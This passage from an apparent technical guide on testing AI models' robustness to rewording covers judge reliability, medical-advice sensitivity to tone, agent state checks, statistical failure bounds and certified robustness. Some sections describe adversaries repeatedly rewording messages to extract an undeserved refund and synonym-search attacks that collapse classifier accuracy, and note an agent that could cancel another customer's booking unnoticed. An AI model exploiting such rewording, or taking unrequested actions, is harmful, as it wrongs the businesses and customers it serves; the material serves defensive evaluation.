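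Other work found that changing the prompt had almost no effect on accuracy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models answered 97% to 99% of law-school admission questions correctly whether they received no system prompt, an expert persona or a strict answer format. The larger of its two test sets had 1,037 questions, enough to show that any differences were negligible for these models. The smaller models showed no significant differences either, but their scores varied too much to rule out an effect.

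The two results are compatible. The LSAT study varied the operator's instructions and left the questions alone, while the word-level changes in *Brittlebench* damaged the questions. A model that answers nearly every question correctly also has little room for its score to vary. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) links high performance to robustness more generally and finds that different perturbations act much like interchangeable noise. That finding is hard to reconcile with the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which lost 6.5% to word-level changes and 0.4% to paraphrases.

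GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were released in 2025, and a buyer can't assume that a model released in 2026 will behave the same way. Multiple-choice results may not apply to free-text answers either. *Green Shielding* (2026) found that hiding the answer options lowered accuracy by 22.2% on one medical benchmark and 3.9% on another.

### Comparing free-text answers

When a customer asks about cancellations, the assistant writes, "You can cancel free of charge within 24 hours." A tester adds a typo to the question, and the answer might come back in either of these forms:

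- "There's no fee if you cancel in the first day."
- "You can cancel free of charge within 48 hours."

Exact matching marks both answers as failures, although only the 48-hour answer changes the policy. It therefore suits labels, dates and amounts of money better than sentences.

Embedding similarity can miss the real fault. The 48-hour answer shares nearly all its words with the original, as a one-word perturbation does, so it may score as more similar to the original than the harmless rewording does. In that case, no threshold, including LLMORPH's default of 0.8, could reject the 48-hour answer and accept the rewording.

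de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, relied on embedding similarity to compare seven open models. They took 19 reasoning problems, mostly in science and maths, and prepared eight versions of each: the unchanged original, a paraphrase, the facts in a new order, a longer text, a shorter text, an academic setting, a business setting, and a "contrastive" version that adds a potentially distracting alternative. Each model solved each version once. The score was the cosine similarity between the model's solution and a reference solution, and the researchers called a response stable if its score moved by less than 0.05.

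| Model | Average similarity to the reference | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.618 | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 0.667 | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% |

The results in the paper's table show no consistent pattern with model size, so they don't support its main finding that larger models are more fragile. The larger model was less stable in the Qwen3 family but more stable in the Hermes and gpt-oss families. On another measure, the average size of the change in score, the larger model did worse for Qwen3 and Hermes and better for gpt-oss.

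The stability rates also don't show how often a model's final answer changed. A wrong number at the end of a long solution hardly affects its embedding, while a correct solution in another style can score lower. The researchers cut off outputs at 1,024 tokens, which may have hurt models that reason at length, and random sampling would have caused some instability even without any rewording. The percentages correspond to 152 cases per model, or 19 problems in all eight versions, so they seem to include the unchanged originals as well as the contrastive versions, which the researchers concede don't strictly preserve meaning.

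A judge model would probably grade both cancellation answers correctly, but changing the judge's own prompt can change its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judge models, giving each two equivalent prompts with different wording and having it choose the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10. Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but they show that the problem occurs.

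Rerunning a judge with the same prompt does not show how sensitive its scores are to the prompt's format. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), where judges graded other models' tool calls, one judge's alignment score moved by at most 0.6 points across sampling temperatures. Changing the prompt's format moved the score by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model. The effect did not appear in the same way for a second pairing, so its size has to be measured case by case.

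Hua and colleagues found their judge much steadier. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed no model's average accuracy by more than a point. But their judge was given the correct answer, and checking a reply against a known answer is easier than choosing between two replies on quality. The judge in an invariance test has two outputs and usually no correct answer, so their result may not apply to it.

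A tester can run a small invariance test on the judge too. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) adds typos, line breaks and synonyms to the judge's prompt and checks whether the scores change. A consistent judge can still be wrong, so people should also label a sample of its comparisons.

### Typos and tone in patients' messages

A patient who writes to a clinic in capitals or with many exclamation marks should get the same medical advice as one who writes neatly. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether four language models give the same advice in both cases: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B, and Palmyra-Med, a 20B model specialised in medicine.

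The messages came from two sources, a set of cancer cases written by GPT-4 with patients' questions, and health questions that people had posted on Reddit. The researchers removed cases in which gender could be medically relevant, which left 61 cancer cases and 147 posts. They then altered each message in nine ways:

- Llama 3 8B swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the language more uncertain, or made it more "colourful" and dramatic.
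- Simple rules added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the text in all lower case or all capitals.

They collected at least three answers to each version and extracted the advice on whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed further clinical resources. They took the correct advice from clinicians' labels.

The largest effects were on the advice about managing at home. The table gives the percentage-point difference from the original messages for seven of the nine perturbations, averaged over the models and both sets of messages. "Reduced care" means the advice moved towards less medical attention.

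| Perturbation | Advice changed | Reduced care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 ± 4.7 | 6.5 ± 2.2 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 ± 3.9 | 3.0 ± 1.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 ± 3.1 | 5.2 ± 2.0 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 ± 3.0 | 3.1 ± 2.0 |
| Typos | 7.0 ± 3.2 | 1.0 ± 2.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 ± 2.8 | 3.5 ± 2.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 ± 2.8 | 3.6 ± 2.7 |

Every perturbation in the table except typos moved the advice significantly towards less care, whereas harmless noise should have moved it in both directions about equally. Many of the changes were also mistakes according to the clinicians' labels. Colourful language raised the rate of wrongly advising less care by 5.9 points, and swapping the gender raised it by 5.1.

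The results for tone are open to two objections. A small model rewrote those messages and made them longer, raising their average length in the cancer set from 115 to 132, so it may have changed more than tone. A doctor might also reasonably take a patient's uncertainty into account. Neither objection applies to extra spaces, which carry no medical information. They still changed the advice about managing at home by 6.4 points and produced about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

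Gourabathina and colleagues also tested the models in simulated conversations, using 1,333 cases from medical exam questions and dermatology, and accuracy again fell after perturbation. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are well behind current models, so the percentages are a poor guide to medical assistants on sale today. However, a clinic could repeat the tests that add extra spaces and exclamation marks on its own system in an afternoon.

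*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) records how clinicians and models answered the same three questions under changes of gender, style and format. Testers can use it to compare a model's sensitivity to these changes with that of the clinicians it would assist.

### Comparing what an agent did

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching for flights and booking one. Its wording matters less than its actions. If a customer asks for the cheapest flight from London to Paris, the agent may search once or three times and describe the result in any words, as long as it books the cheapest flight.

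Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, bases metamorphic relations for agents on this idea. Let $S_0$ be the state of the booking system before the request, $S_f$ its state after the agent has handled the original request, and $S_f'$ its state after a reworded one. A verifier $v$ returns 1 if the final state meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The relation is

$$v(S_f, S_0) = v(S_f', S_0).$$

The final states can differ as long as each meets the goal. If the goal is to book the cheapest flight and two flights are tied, the agent may book either. A short program can check whether the goal was met, so the test needs no embedding or judge.

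The experiment used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and actions, and Reflexion, which adds a review after failures. Lightly perturbed requests had synonyms, new date formats or constraints in a different order. Heavier ones also had paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Half of the runs included faults in the tool results. The 1,280 episodes comprised two runs of every combination and a separate experiment on types of fault.

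Gemini's success rate fell from 96.88% (155 of 160 episodes) on the original requests to 88.12% (141 of 160) on the more heavily perturbed ones. GPT-4o's successes fell from 152 to 142. A fall of this size in both models probably reflects a real effect, but each task contributed eight episodes to each figure, so Gemini's 14 extra failures could have come from as few as two tasks. The heavier perturbations also made the tasks harder as well as changing the wording, since following a correction partway through is harder than carrying out a request that was right from the start.

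Other conclusions in the paper rest on very small differences. It recommends simpler agent designs partly because ReAct did better than Reflexion under perturbation, but with Gemini, ReAct succeeded on 72 of the 80 heavily perturbed requests and Reflexion on 69.

The experiment on faults perturbed the tool results. Each type of fault had 80 episodes:

| Fault in the tool results | Failed episodes out of 80 |
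|---|---|
| Timeouts | 1 |
| Incomplete responses | 2 |
| A mixture of faults | 3 |
| Refusals because of too many requests | 5 |

Gupta concludes that refusals do the most damage. That is plausible, since some agents gave up instead of waiting and trying again, but five failures against three could easily be chance. An airline would need far more tasks, and more than two runs of each. Reruns are needed even with the temperature set to zero. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that the same prompt can still produce different outputs because of the hardware and the way the software runs.

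A verifier also checks only the conditions written into it. The travel example in *ReliabilityBench* checks that the right flight has a confirmed booking in the right passenger's name. An agent that made this booking would pass even if it also cancelled another customer's seat or gave the wrong departure time in its reply. A tester can catch the cancellation by comparing the whole database before and after each run and reporting any change the request did not call for. The wrong departure time appears only in the agent's reply, so the tester has to check the reply against the booking.

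## What a test result can guarantee

Suppose the airline picks 200 customer messages at random, swaps the city in each one, and finds that its sentiment classifier never changes its label. The airline might want to make any of these claims:

- No label changed in these 200 tests.
- With 95% confidence, a city swap changes the label in fewer than 1.5% of such messages.
- No city on the airline's list can change the label of one particular message.

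The test log supports the claim about the 200 tests. The claim about 1.5% also needs a short calculation and several assumptions. The claim about every city on the list needs a test of every city or a mathematical proof. The airline can settle that claim by testing all forty cities if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, but most sets of perturbations are far too large to test in full.

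### The bound after a run of passes

If a share $p$ of all such tests would fail, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. A classifier with a failure rate of 1% would pass 200 tests in a row about 13% of the time, so 200 passes don't rule out a rate of 1%. The 95% bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

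Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, the bound is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The DistilBERT model that never failed on synonyms in about 200 reviews could therefore have a true failure rate of up to $3/200$, or 1.5%, even if every review contained a synonym swap.

The table gives the number of passes, without a single failure, that a team needs for stricter targets.

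| Claimed failure rate | Passes needed for 95% confidence | Passes needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| below 5% | 59 | 90 |
| below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

One failure among 3,000 tests raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.10% to about 0.16%. Some software reports a slightly higher bound after a run with no failures, because it calculates a two-sided interval and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, which gives a bound of 1.8% after 200 passes and no failures.

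### What the bound assumes

The tester must draw the cases at random from the inputs the claim is about. A random sample of September's messages supports a claim about September, but a snowstorm in December may bring different messages. Sentences from templates support a claim about those templates.

A bound on the average failure rate also gives little information about any one group. If the airline spreads 3,000 tests evenly over forty cities, each city gets 75, and 75 passes only show that the failure rate for that city is below 3.9%. A classifier that failed on 3.9% of messages about Denver and none about the other cities would have an average failure rate just under 0.1%.

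The 0.1% bound also requires the results to be independent. If the 3,000 passes come from 300 messages with ten cities tried in each, the bound could be as weak as 1%, because pairs made from the same message tend to pass or fail together.

The bound applies only to the version the team tested. If the team finds a failure, retrains the model and reruns the same tests, a clean result may only show that the model has learned those cases. Fresh tests avoid this problem if the team reports every batch. If the true failure rate is 1%, a team that runs five batches of 200 tests has about an even chance of getting at least one clean batch to report.

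Finally, the tests must be valid. If only 40 of the 200 messages named a city, only those 40 count, and the bound rises to about 7%. A comparison that misses real failures weakens the result too. With one that catches 75% of them, as Cho and colleagues aimed for when they set their similarity thresholds, 3,000 passes support a bound of 0.13%. (False positives, by contrast, make a clean run harder to achieve.)

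When a language model is the judge, its mistakes also affect the bound. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a method for using imperfect judges to certify models, and warns that any bias in the human-labelled calibration data carries over into the certificate. It also advises against relying on such certificates alone in high-stakes settings.

### People who keep trying

A low average failure rate is useful when customers write to the airline without caring how the classifier labels their messages, but much less useful when someone benefits from a wrong answer and can keep trying.

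Suppose the airline's chat assistant correctly refuses a refund, but 2% of rewordings would make it approve one. If the attempts are independent, a customer who tries 20 rewordings succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

With 100 attempts the chance is 87%. The 3,000 passes that support a bound of 0.1% offer little protection here. If the true rate is 0.1%, a customer who tries 3,000 variants has a 95% chance of finding one that works.

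Real attempts are not independent, so the airline can't determine its risk from the average failure rate alone. If 2% of requests fail under every rewording and the rest never fail, someone who tries 20 rewordings of one request still has a 2% chance of causing a failure. If the failures are spread out so that no request fails under more than one of its 20 rewordings, the chance is 40%.

People who want a particular answer from a model can also search for wording that produces it, instead of guessing. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) ran a program that replaced words in film reviews with synonyms chosen to cause errors, and a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. Such programs sometimes change the meaning of a text, so part of that drop may not reflect mistakes by the model. But a small change that preserves the meaning can also cause an error. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial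 Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review that contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". A classifier correctly labelled the review negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

### Combinations of changes

If a message has ten words that can each be replaced by any of five synonyms, each of those words has six options, including the original. The number of possible texts is

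$$6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176.$$

Checking every variant of that one message at a hundred tests per second would take a week. Film reviews are longer, and Jia and colleagues calculated that those in IMDB, a standard dataset, had a median of $10^{31}$ variants under their substitution rules. One review had $10^{271}$.

Testing each synonym by itself takes only 50 runs, but a classifier that passes them all can still fail when several words change together. Suppose a classifier gives the message an 80% probability of being negative, and each swap lowers this by four points. No single swap changes the label, but eight swaps bring the probability down to 48%.

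Random sampling can also miss failures. If the airline tests 3,000 random combinations and all of them pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.1%, or about 60,000 versions of the same message.

Training on random variants has a similar weakness. Jia and colleagues added four random variants of each review to the training data of a small neural network. A search program could still find combinations of changes that made most of its correct answers wrong, reducing its accuracy to 35.2%.

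### Proofs that use the weights

Interval bound propagation checks all combinations of allowed word replacements at once. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, the method finds the range of values across the original word and its allowed replacements. It then calculates the range for each unit in the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the output. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, no combination of allowed replacements can change the answer.

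For a unit that computes $y = \sum_j a_j z_j + b$, where each input $z_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the lowest possible value is

$$y_{\min} = \sum_{a_j > 0} a_j \ell_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j u_j + b.$$

As a toy example, take a two-word message in which one number represents each word. Across all the allowed synonyms, $z_1$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and $z_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.1. The classifier computes $2z_1 - z_2 - 0.5$ and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. The lowest possible score is

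$$2(0.6) - 0.1 - 0.5 = 0.6,$$

so every variant comes out positive. The calculation takes the same effort for these two intervals whether they cover five synonyms or five hundred. It does require the values of $a_j$ and $b$, which are the model's weights, so a buyer with only black-box access can't do it.

The intervals are often wider than they need to be. For example, $x - x$ is always 0, but if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and returns a range from −1 to 1. This extra width can build up from layer to layer. If the final range allows more than one label, the method has not proved whether the label can change.

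Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep the worst-case bound small. The table shows their results for one type of network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The true share of reviews that a model gets right under every allowed substitution lies between the two figures in that model's row.

| Training | Right on the worst variant a search found (%) | Proved right on every variant (%) |
|---|---|---|
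| Standard | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random variants added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| With the bound | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The training that produced the guarantee took two to four times as long as standard training and lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 89% to 81%. Once the model was trained, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search program took over three hours. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same idea to changed characters as well as synonyms, and reports accuracy on ordinary text comparable to that of other training methods, so the loss of accuracy may depend on the task and the perturbations.

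A certificate covers only the word substitutions in its table, so it does not cover typos or unlisted synonyms. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight replacements per word, chosen by similarity and by whether they fitted the sentence. Their proof does not show that these replacements keep the sentiment. They relied on human judgements from earlier work for that.

Jia and colleagues considered getting the same guarantee without extra work by making the model treat all similar words as one word. They found that chains of similar words soon connect opposites. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would end up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

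The networks in these experiments were small. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bound propagation gave no usable result on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### Proofs that use only the outputs

Randomized smoothing can do without the weights because it certifies a new system built around the old one. Ye and colleagues' version works like this:

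1. Make many copies of the message, replacing each word in each copy with a random choice from a list of related words, which includes the word itself.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the label that gets the most votes.

If a customer replaces a word with a synonym, the list for the new word shares most of its entries with the list for the old one. The random copies of the two messages therefore come mostly from the same pool of texts, and the votes can't differ by much. Let $o_i$ be the smallest overlap between the list for word $i$ and the list for any of its synonyms. However many of the $L$ words the customer changes, the share of votes for any label moves by at most

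$$q = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L} o_i.$$

The leading label's vote share could fall by $q$ while the runner-up's rises by $q$, so the answer is safe if the lead is greater than $2q$. With ten words and an overlap of 98% for each, $q$ is about 18 percentage points, and the lead must exceed about 37 points. The system can therefore certify an answer that wins by 90% to 10%, but not one that wins by 65% to 35%. It estimates the vote shares from a finite number of copies, so the certificate comes with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

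Ye and colleagues also prove that tightening these bounds requires more information about the model than the vote shares of its top two labels. For any pair of shares, some classifier produces them and has votes that shift by the full amount.

On IMDB, the smoothed BERT classifier was certifiably right on 87.35% of reviews, even with every word open to replacement. The length of the word lists matters a great deal, as results for a smaller network show:

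| Maximum words per list | Accuracy on ordinary reviews (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 50 | 88.5 | 77.3 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 250 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

Longer lists tend to overlap more, so the two columns move closer together. They also let the random copies drift further from the original meaning, so the vote is wrong more often. In its own comparison, the 2022 study that tried intervals on BERT found a larger drop in ordinary accuracy for *SAFER*, from 96% to 82%, in exchange for some extra robustness. Results also vary by dataset, and on Amazon reviews the same method certified only 24.92%.

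The airline could put this voting system around a vendor's classifier without seeing the weights, but the certificate would apply only to the vote. Messages sent straight to the classifier, as before, would have no guarantee. Each message the airline wanted to protect would also need its own certificate. The 87.35% is an estimate of how often certification succeeds, and applying it to future reviews again depends on the assumptions about sampling.

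### Certificates that cover too much

Synonym tables don't cover inserted or deleted words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers both, along with substitutions, by deleting words or parts of words at random before each vote. An original text and an edited one still share many fragments, which is enough for a proof. With RoBERTa as the underlying classifier, the system used 1,000 samples to choose a label and 4,000 more to certify it. Its ordinary accuracy was at most about two points lower than that of earlier smoothing methods.

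In some cases, the certificate covered a set of edits up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than before for at least half of the texts. The number of possible edits grows very quickly as more words are changed. In a text of 100 words with a vocabulary of 50,000, one word can be substituted in about five million ways, and each further substitution multiplies that number by around a million or more. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude therefore amounts to about five extra edits.

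These certified sets can also include edits that should change the answer. Inserting one word turns "The crew was helpful" into "The crew was not helpful". If a proof shows that no single insertion changes the classifier's label for the first sentence, the classifier must get one of the two sentences wrong. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that the number of edits is only a proxy for similarity of meaning. A larger certified set may be a sign of undersensitivity, particularly for short messages.

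### What is possible for large language models

Smoothing works with a model behind an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certified ChatGPT-3.5 this way, using 1,000 altered copies of each input. The certificates covered an average of 1.58 word substitutions for film reviews, 3.51 for news stories and 1.16 for school maths problems.

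A language model first shortens each input to its most informative words, and the certificate covers only changes to the shortened text. If a customer swaps one word in the full message, the model might keep different words, so the shortened text could change in several places.

The proof also multiplies the possible shift in votes by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how stable the model's predictions are when the meaning stays the same. Unless that factor is 1, the certificate assumes part of the stability it is meant to prove. The certified numbers are best read as estimates that depend on this assumption.

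Cost is another obstacle. At 1,000 copies per message, an airline that receives 10,000 messages a day would have to pay for ten million model calls daily. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual requirement as tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input and describes this as impractical for large models that process images and text. It presents ways to use fewer samples, but only for changes to the images.

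Recent work on certifying large language models therefore mostly estimates how often they fail. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. A tester writes a program that describes a range of situations and how likely each one is. The program then draws prompts at random, checks the model's responses, and calculates an exact confidence interval for the failure rate. The paper reports with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small open model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts drawn from an adversarial distribution.

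For each prompt, *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the model will produce a forbidden output, accounting for the randomness in the model's answers. Its figure for the share of all such prompts that are risky is a statistical estimate, based on 300 sampled prompts per task. In its privacy test, at least 42% of prompts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence.

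Nazeri and colleagues show that a model can give unwanted outputs even when none appear in a sample. They sampled answers from Llama 3.2 3B to one fixed prompt and saw no unwanted output. In one setting, this put the probability of such an output between zero and 5.2%. They then used the model's internals to search for unwanted answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each unwanted answer they found added a known amount to the lower bound, raising it to about 4 in 10 million. This is small, but it disproves the claim that the model never gives such an answer. Ten million requests with that prompt would produce at least about four unwanted answers on average.

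### Whether a statistical bound is a guarantee

Chaudhary and colleagues make a strong case that statistical certification from outputs is the strongest guarantee attainable in real deployments. They argue that white-box proofs don't scale to modern models, lose too much precision, and need weights that vendors won't share. With so many possible inputs, some failures are inevitable, so the useful question is how often they occur.

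Using a program to draw the test prompts removes two of the assumptions that weaken ordinary test suites. The sample is random and independent by design, and anyone can read the program to see what it covers. Other industries accept this kind of evidence. A manufacturer that opens 300 randomly chosen parachutes without a failure can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the batch would fail.

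The argument holds for a failure rate, because a bound with stated assumptions is a real guarantee about that rate. That is enough for an airline that wants to know how many messages will reach the wrong queue. But a language system, unlike a parachute, may face people who search for ways to make it fail. Someone who wants an undeserved refund may reword a message thousands of times, and a bound on the average doesn't limit what they can find. Including adversarial prompts in the test distribution helps, but the result is still an average over the prompts that the tester thought to describe.

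Smoothing can also sometimes provide a stronger guarantee from outputs alone, at least for classifiers and small sets of changes, if operators are willing to make the extra calls. Statistical certification is therefore the strongest attainable guarantee more because of what is practical at scale than because of what black-box access allows.

An operator can match its wording to its evidence:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
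|---|---|
| 200 passes on messages that a tester picked by hand | "No label changed in 200 tests." |
| 3,000 independent passes on a random sample of September's messages that name a city | "With 95% confidence, a random city swap from our list changes the label in fewer than 0.1% of messages like September's." |
| All forty listed cities tried in one message, with a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text | "None of these forty cities changes the label of this message." |
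| A smoothing certificate for one message | "With 99% confidence, no combination of the listed synonyms changes our voting system's answer to this message." |

Each statement should also give the system version and test date. None of this evidence supports the claim "Our classifier is robust to changes in wording", which doesn't specify the changes, the messages or the tolerance.

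## Using the results in a business deployment

The airline wants its classifier to sort 10,000 messages a day into a complaints queue, which staff answer within a day, and a general queue, which they answer within a week. A sensitivity profile shows how often each type of perturbation changes the classifier's answer. To decide whether to release the classifier, the airline also needs to know how often each type occurs in customers' messages and how much harm a mistake does.

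### Which perturbations customers produce

A suite can contain perturbations that hardly any customer produces. Cho and colleagues' catalogue, for example, includes replacing letters with similar-looking ones. To find out which perturbations matter, the airline counts them in its own traffic. A script can count links, user handles and messages written entirely in capitals over a whole year. Typos are harder to count because a script may flag surnames and booking codes as misspellings, so staff read a random sample of 2,000 messages.

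A sample of 2,000 messages is too small to measure rare features. If 4 of the 2,000 are in capitals, the true share could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%. A year-long count is much better where a script can do it.

Real messages also make better test cases. Staff can correct the typos in real messages, rather than add artificial ones to clean messages, and run both versions. The failure rate then reflects the typos that customers actually make. A script can create similar pairs by removing a link or converting an all-capitals message to ordinary case.

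### How many answers change

For each type of perturbation $i$, let $f_i$ be the share of messages that contain it and $r_i$ the failure rate. With $N$ messages a day, the expected number of changed answers is

$$E = N\sum_i f_i r_i.$$

Here is the calculation with made-up figures for the airline:

| Feature of the message | Messages per day | Failure rate | Changed answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
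| Typos | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| Link or user handle | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| All capitals | 20 | 40% | 8 |

Capitals have by far the highest failure rate but cause only 8 of the 88 changed answers a day. Typos cause 60, although the classifier gives 97% of misspelled messages the same answer as their corrected versions. A team that fixed faults in order of failure rate would start with capitals, and at least 80 changed answers a day would remain after that fix.

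The total is only an estimate. It counts a message twice if a typo and a link would each change the answer, and it misses messages where only the two together would change it.

City names need a slightly different calculation, because there is no "clean" city to compare with. Suppose 500 messages a day name a city, and swapping it changes the queue for 20 of them. There are only two queues and the city shouldn't matter, so one answer in each of those 20 pairs is wrong. If the test picks replacement cities in proportion to how often they appear in real traffic, the original message will be the misrouted one in about half the pairs, or about 10 customers a day.

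### When some errors cost more

So far, every changed answer has counted equally. But suppose a general message in the complaints queue costs the airline £1 in staff time, while a complaint in the general queue costs £40 on average, because some of those customers miss a connection or book their next flight elsewhere. The test log now has to record the direction of each change. Assuming the answers to the clean versions were right, the costs might look like this:

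| Feature of the message | General messages sent to complaints | Complaints sent to general | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 57 | 3 | £177 |
| Link or user handle | 19 | 1 | £59 |
| All capitals | 0 | 8 | £320 |

Capitals move from last place to first. In this example, people who write in capitals are mostly complaining, so all eight errors on their messages are expensive.

The £177 estimate for typos depends heavily on three missed complaints, though. If the airline found them in a test of 2,000 pairs, the 95% interval for the expected number is roughly 0.6 to 8.8. The daily cost could then be anywhere from about £85 to £400, and at the upper end typos would cost more than capitals. The airline can narrow this range fastest by running extra typo tests on complaints, since errors on those messages are the expensive ones.

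Weighting by frequency has a more serious drawback: it discounts faults that affect few people. If the classifier misroutes most complaints from customers with surnames common in one small community, the formula may show only two or three errors a day, even though the service hardly works for those customers. The airline should therefore also limit the failure rate for each group of customers, whatever the group's share of the traffic.

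### Setting a tolerance and deciding on release

The airline can convert a budget for errors into a tolerance for each type of perturbation. If it accepts a cost of up to $B_i$ a day, and a changed answer costs $c_i$ on average, the highest acceptable failure rate is

$$r_i^{\max} = \frac{B_i}{N f_i c_i}.$$

With a budget of £100 a day for each type, the tolerances and test results are:

| Feature of the message | Highest acceptable rate | Failures in the test | 95% interval | Result |
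|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 1.7% | 60 of 2,000 | 2.3% to 3.8% | too high |
| Link or user handle | 3.4% | 20 of 1,000 | 1.2% to 3.1% | acceptable |
| All capitals | 12.5% | 40 of 100 | 30% to 50% | too high |

A business can tolerate a much higher error rate on messages in capitals than on messages with typos because so few messages are in capitals, even though each error on them costs more.

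Comparing the tolerance with the whole interval is safer than comparing it with the measured rate alone. If the tolerance falls inside the interval, the airline needs more test cases before it can decide. It should also set the tolerances before it sees any results, because a team with a launch date can usually find a reason to accept the measured rate.

Two results are too high, but the airline has options besides full release and cancellation. US bank regulators describe one in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The airline could also run the classifier alongside its staff for two weeks, without acting on its answers, to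 see how often it disagrees with them on real messages.

### Working around a known sensitivity

Only about 20 messages in capitals arrive each day, so the airline can have a person sort them all. At £1 each, that costs £20 a day and avoids £320 in errors, without any change to the classifier.

The same reasoning applies to other doubtful messages. If having a person check a message costs £1 and missing a complaint costs £40, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a missed complaint is above $1/40$, or 2.5%. The airline needs a reliable estimate of that chance, which a classifier's confidence score may not provide.

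Converting every message to lower case would also remove the sensitivity to capitals, because the classifier would receive the same text either way. But it would erase the meaning that capitals sometimes carry, such as the difference between "US" and "us". No classifier could then pass one of the tests that Cho and colleagues suggest prioritising, in which sentiment should become stronger when a text's nouns and adjectives are put in capitals.

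Messages with typos are too common to send to people, so the airline might add a spelling corrector. Suppose it halves the typo failure rate to 1.5%, which is within the tolerance, and so reduces the changed answers from 60 to 30. If the corrector also damages some of the 8,000 messages without typos and changes the answer for 0.2% of them, that adds 16 changed answers, so the total falls only to 46. A test on misspelled messages alone would miss these 16, so the airline also has to test the corrector and classifier together on messages without typos.

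The software can replace each city name with a placeholder such as "CITY". If it finds every city name, swapping cities can't change the answer, but it will miss some nicknames and misspellings. The replacement can also remove relevant information, since "You sent my bag to Denver instead of Dallas" becomes "You sent my bag to CITY instead of CITY". Numbered placeholders such as "CITY1" and "CITY2" keep the two cities distinct.

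The airline can also classify several variants of a message and use the majority answer, as randomized smoothing does. If each of five variants had an independent 20% chance of a wrong answer, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But variants of one message tend to go wrong together. If they always did, the majority would be wrong 20% of the time, even though the airline would make five times as many model calls. The airline can still use split votes to identify messages that a person should check.

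### Retraining on the failed tests

A team with hundreds of failed tests may want to train the model on them. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, measured whether the gains extend to behaviours that were not in the training tests. They trained BERT models on CheckList's suites for sentiment analysis, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, and divided the suites in several ways:

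- In the easiest setting, they trained on some cases of every behaviour and tested on other cases of the same behaviours.
- In a harder one, they left out one behaviour at a time, such as negated positive statements, and tested on that.
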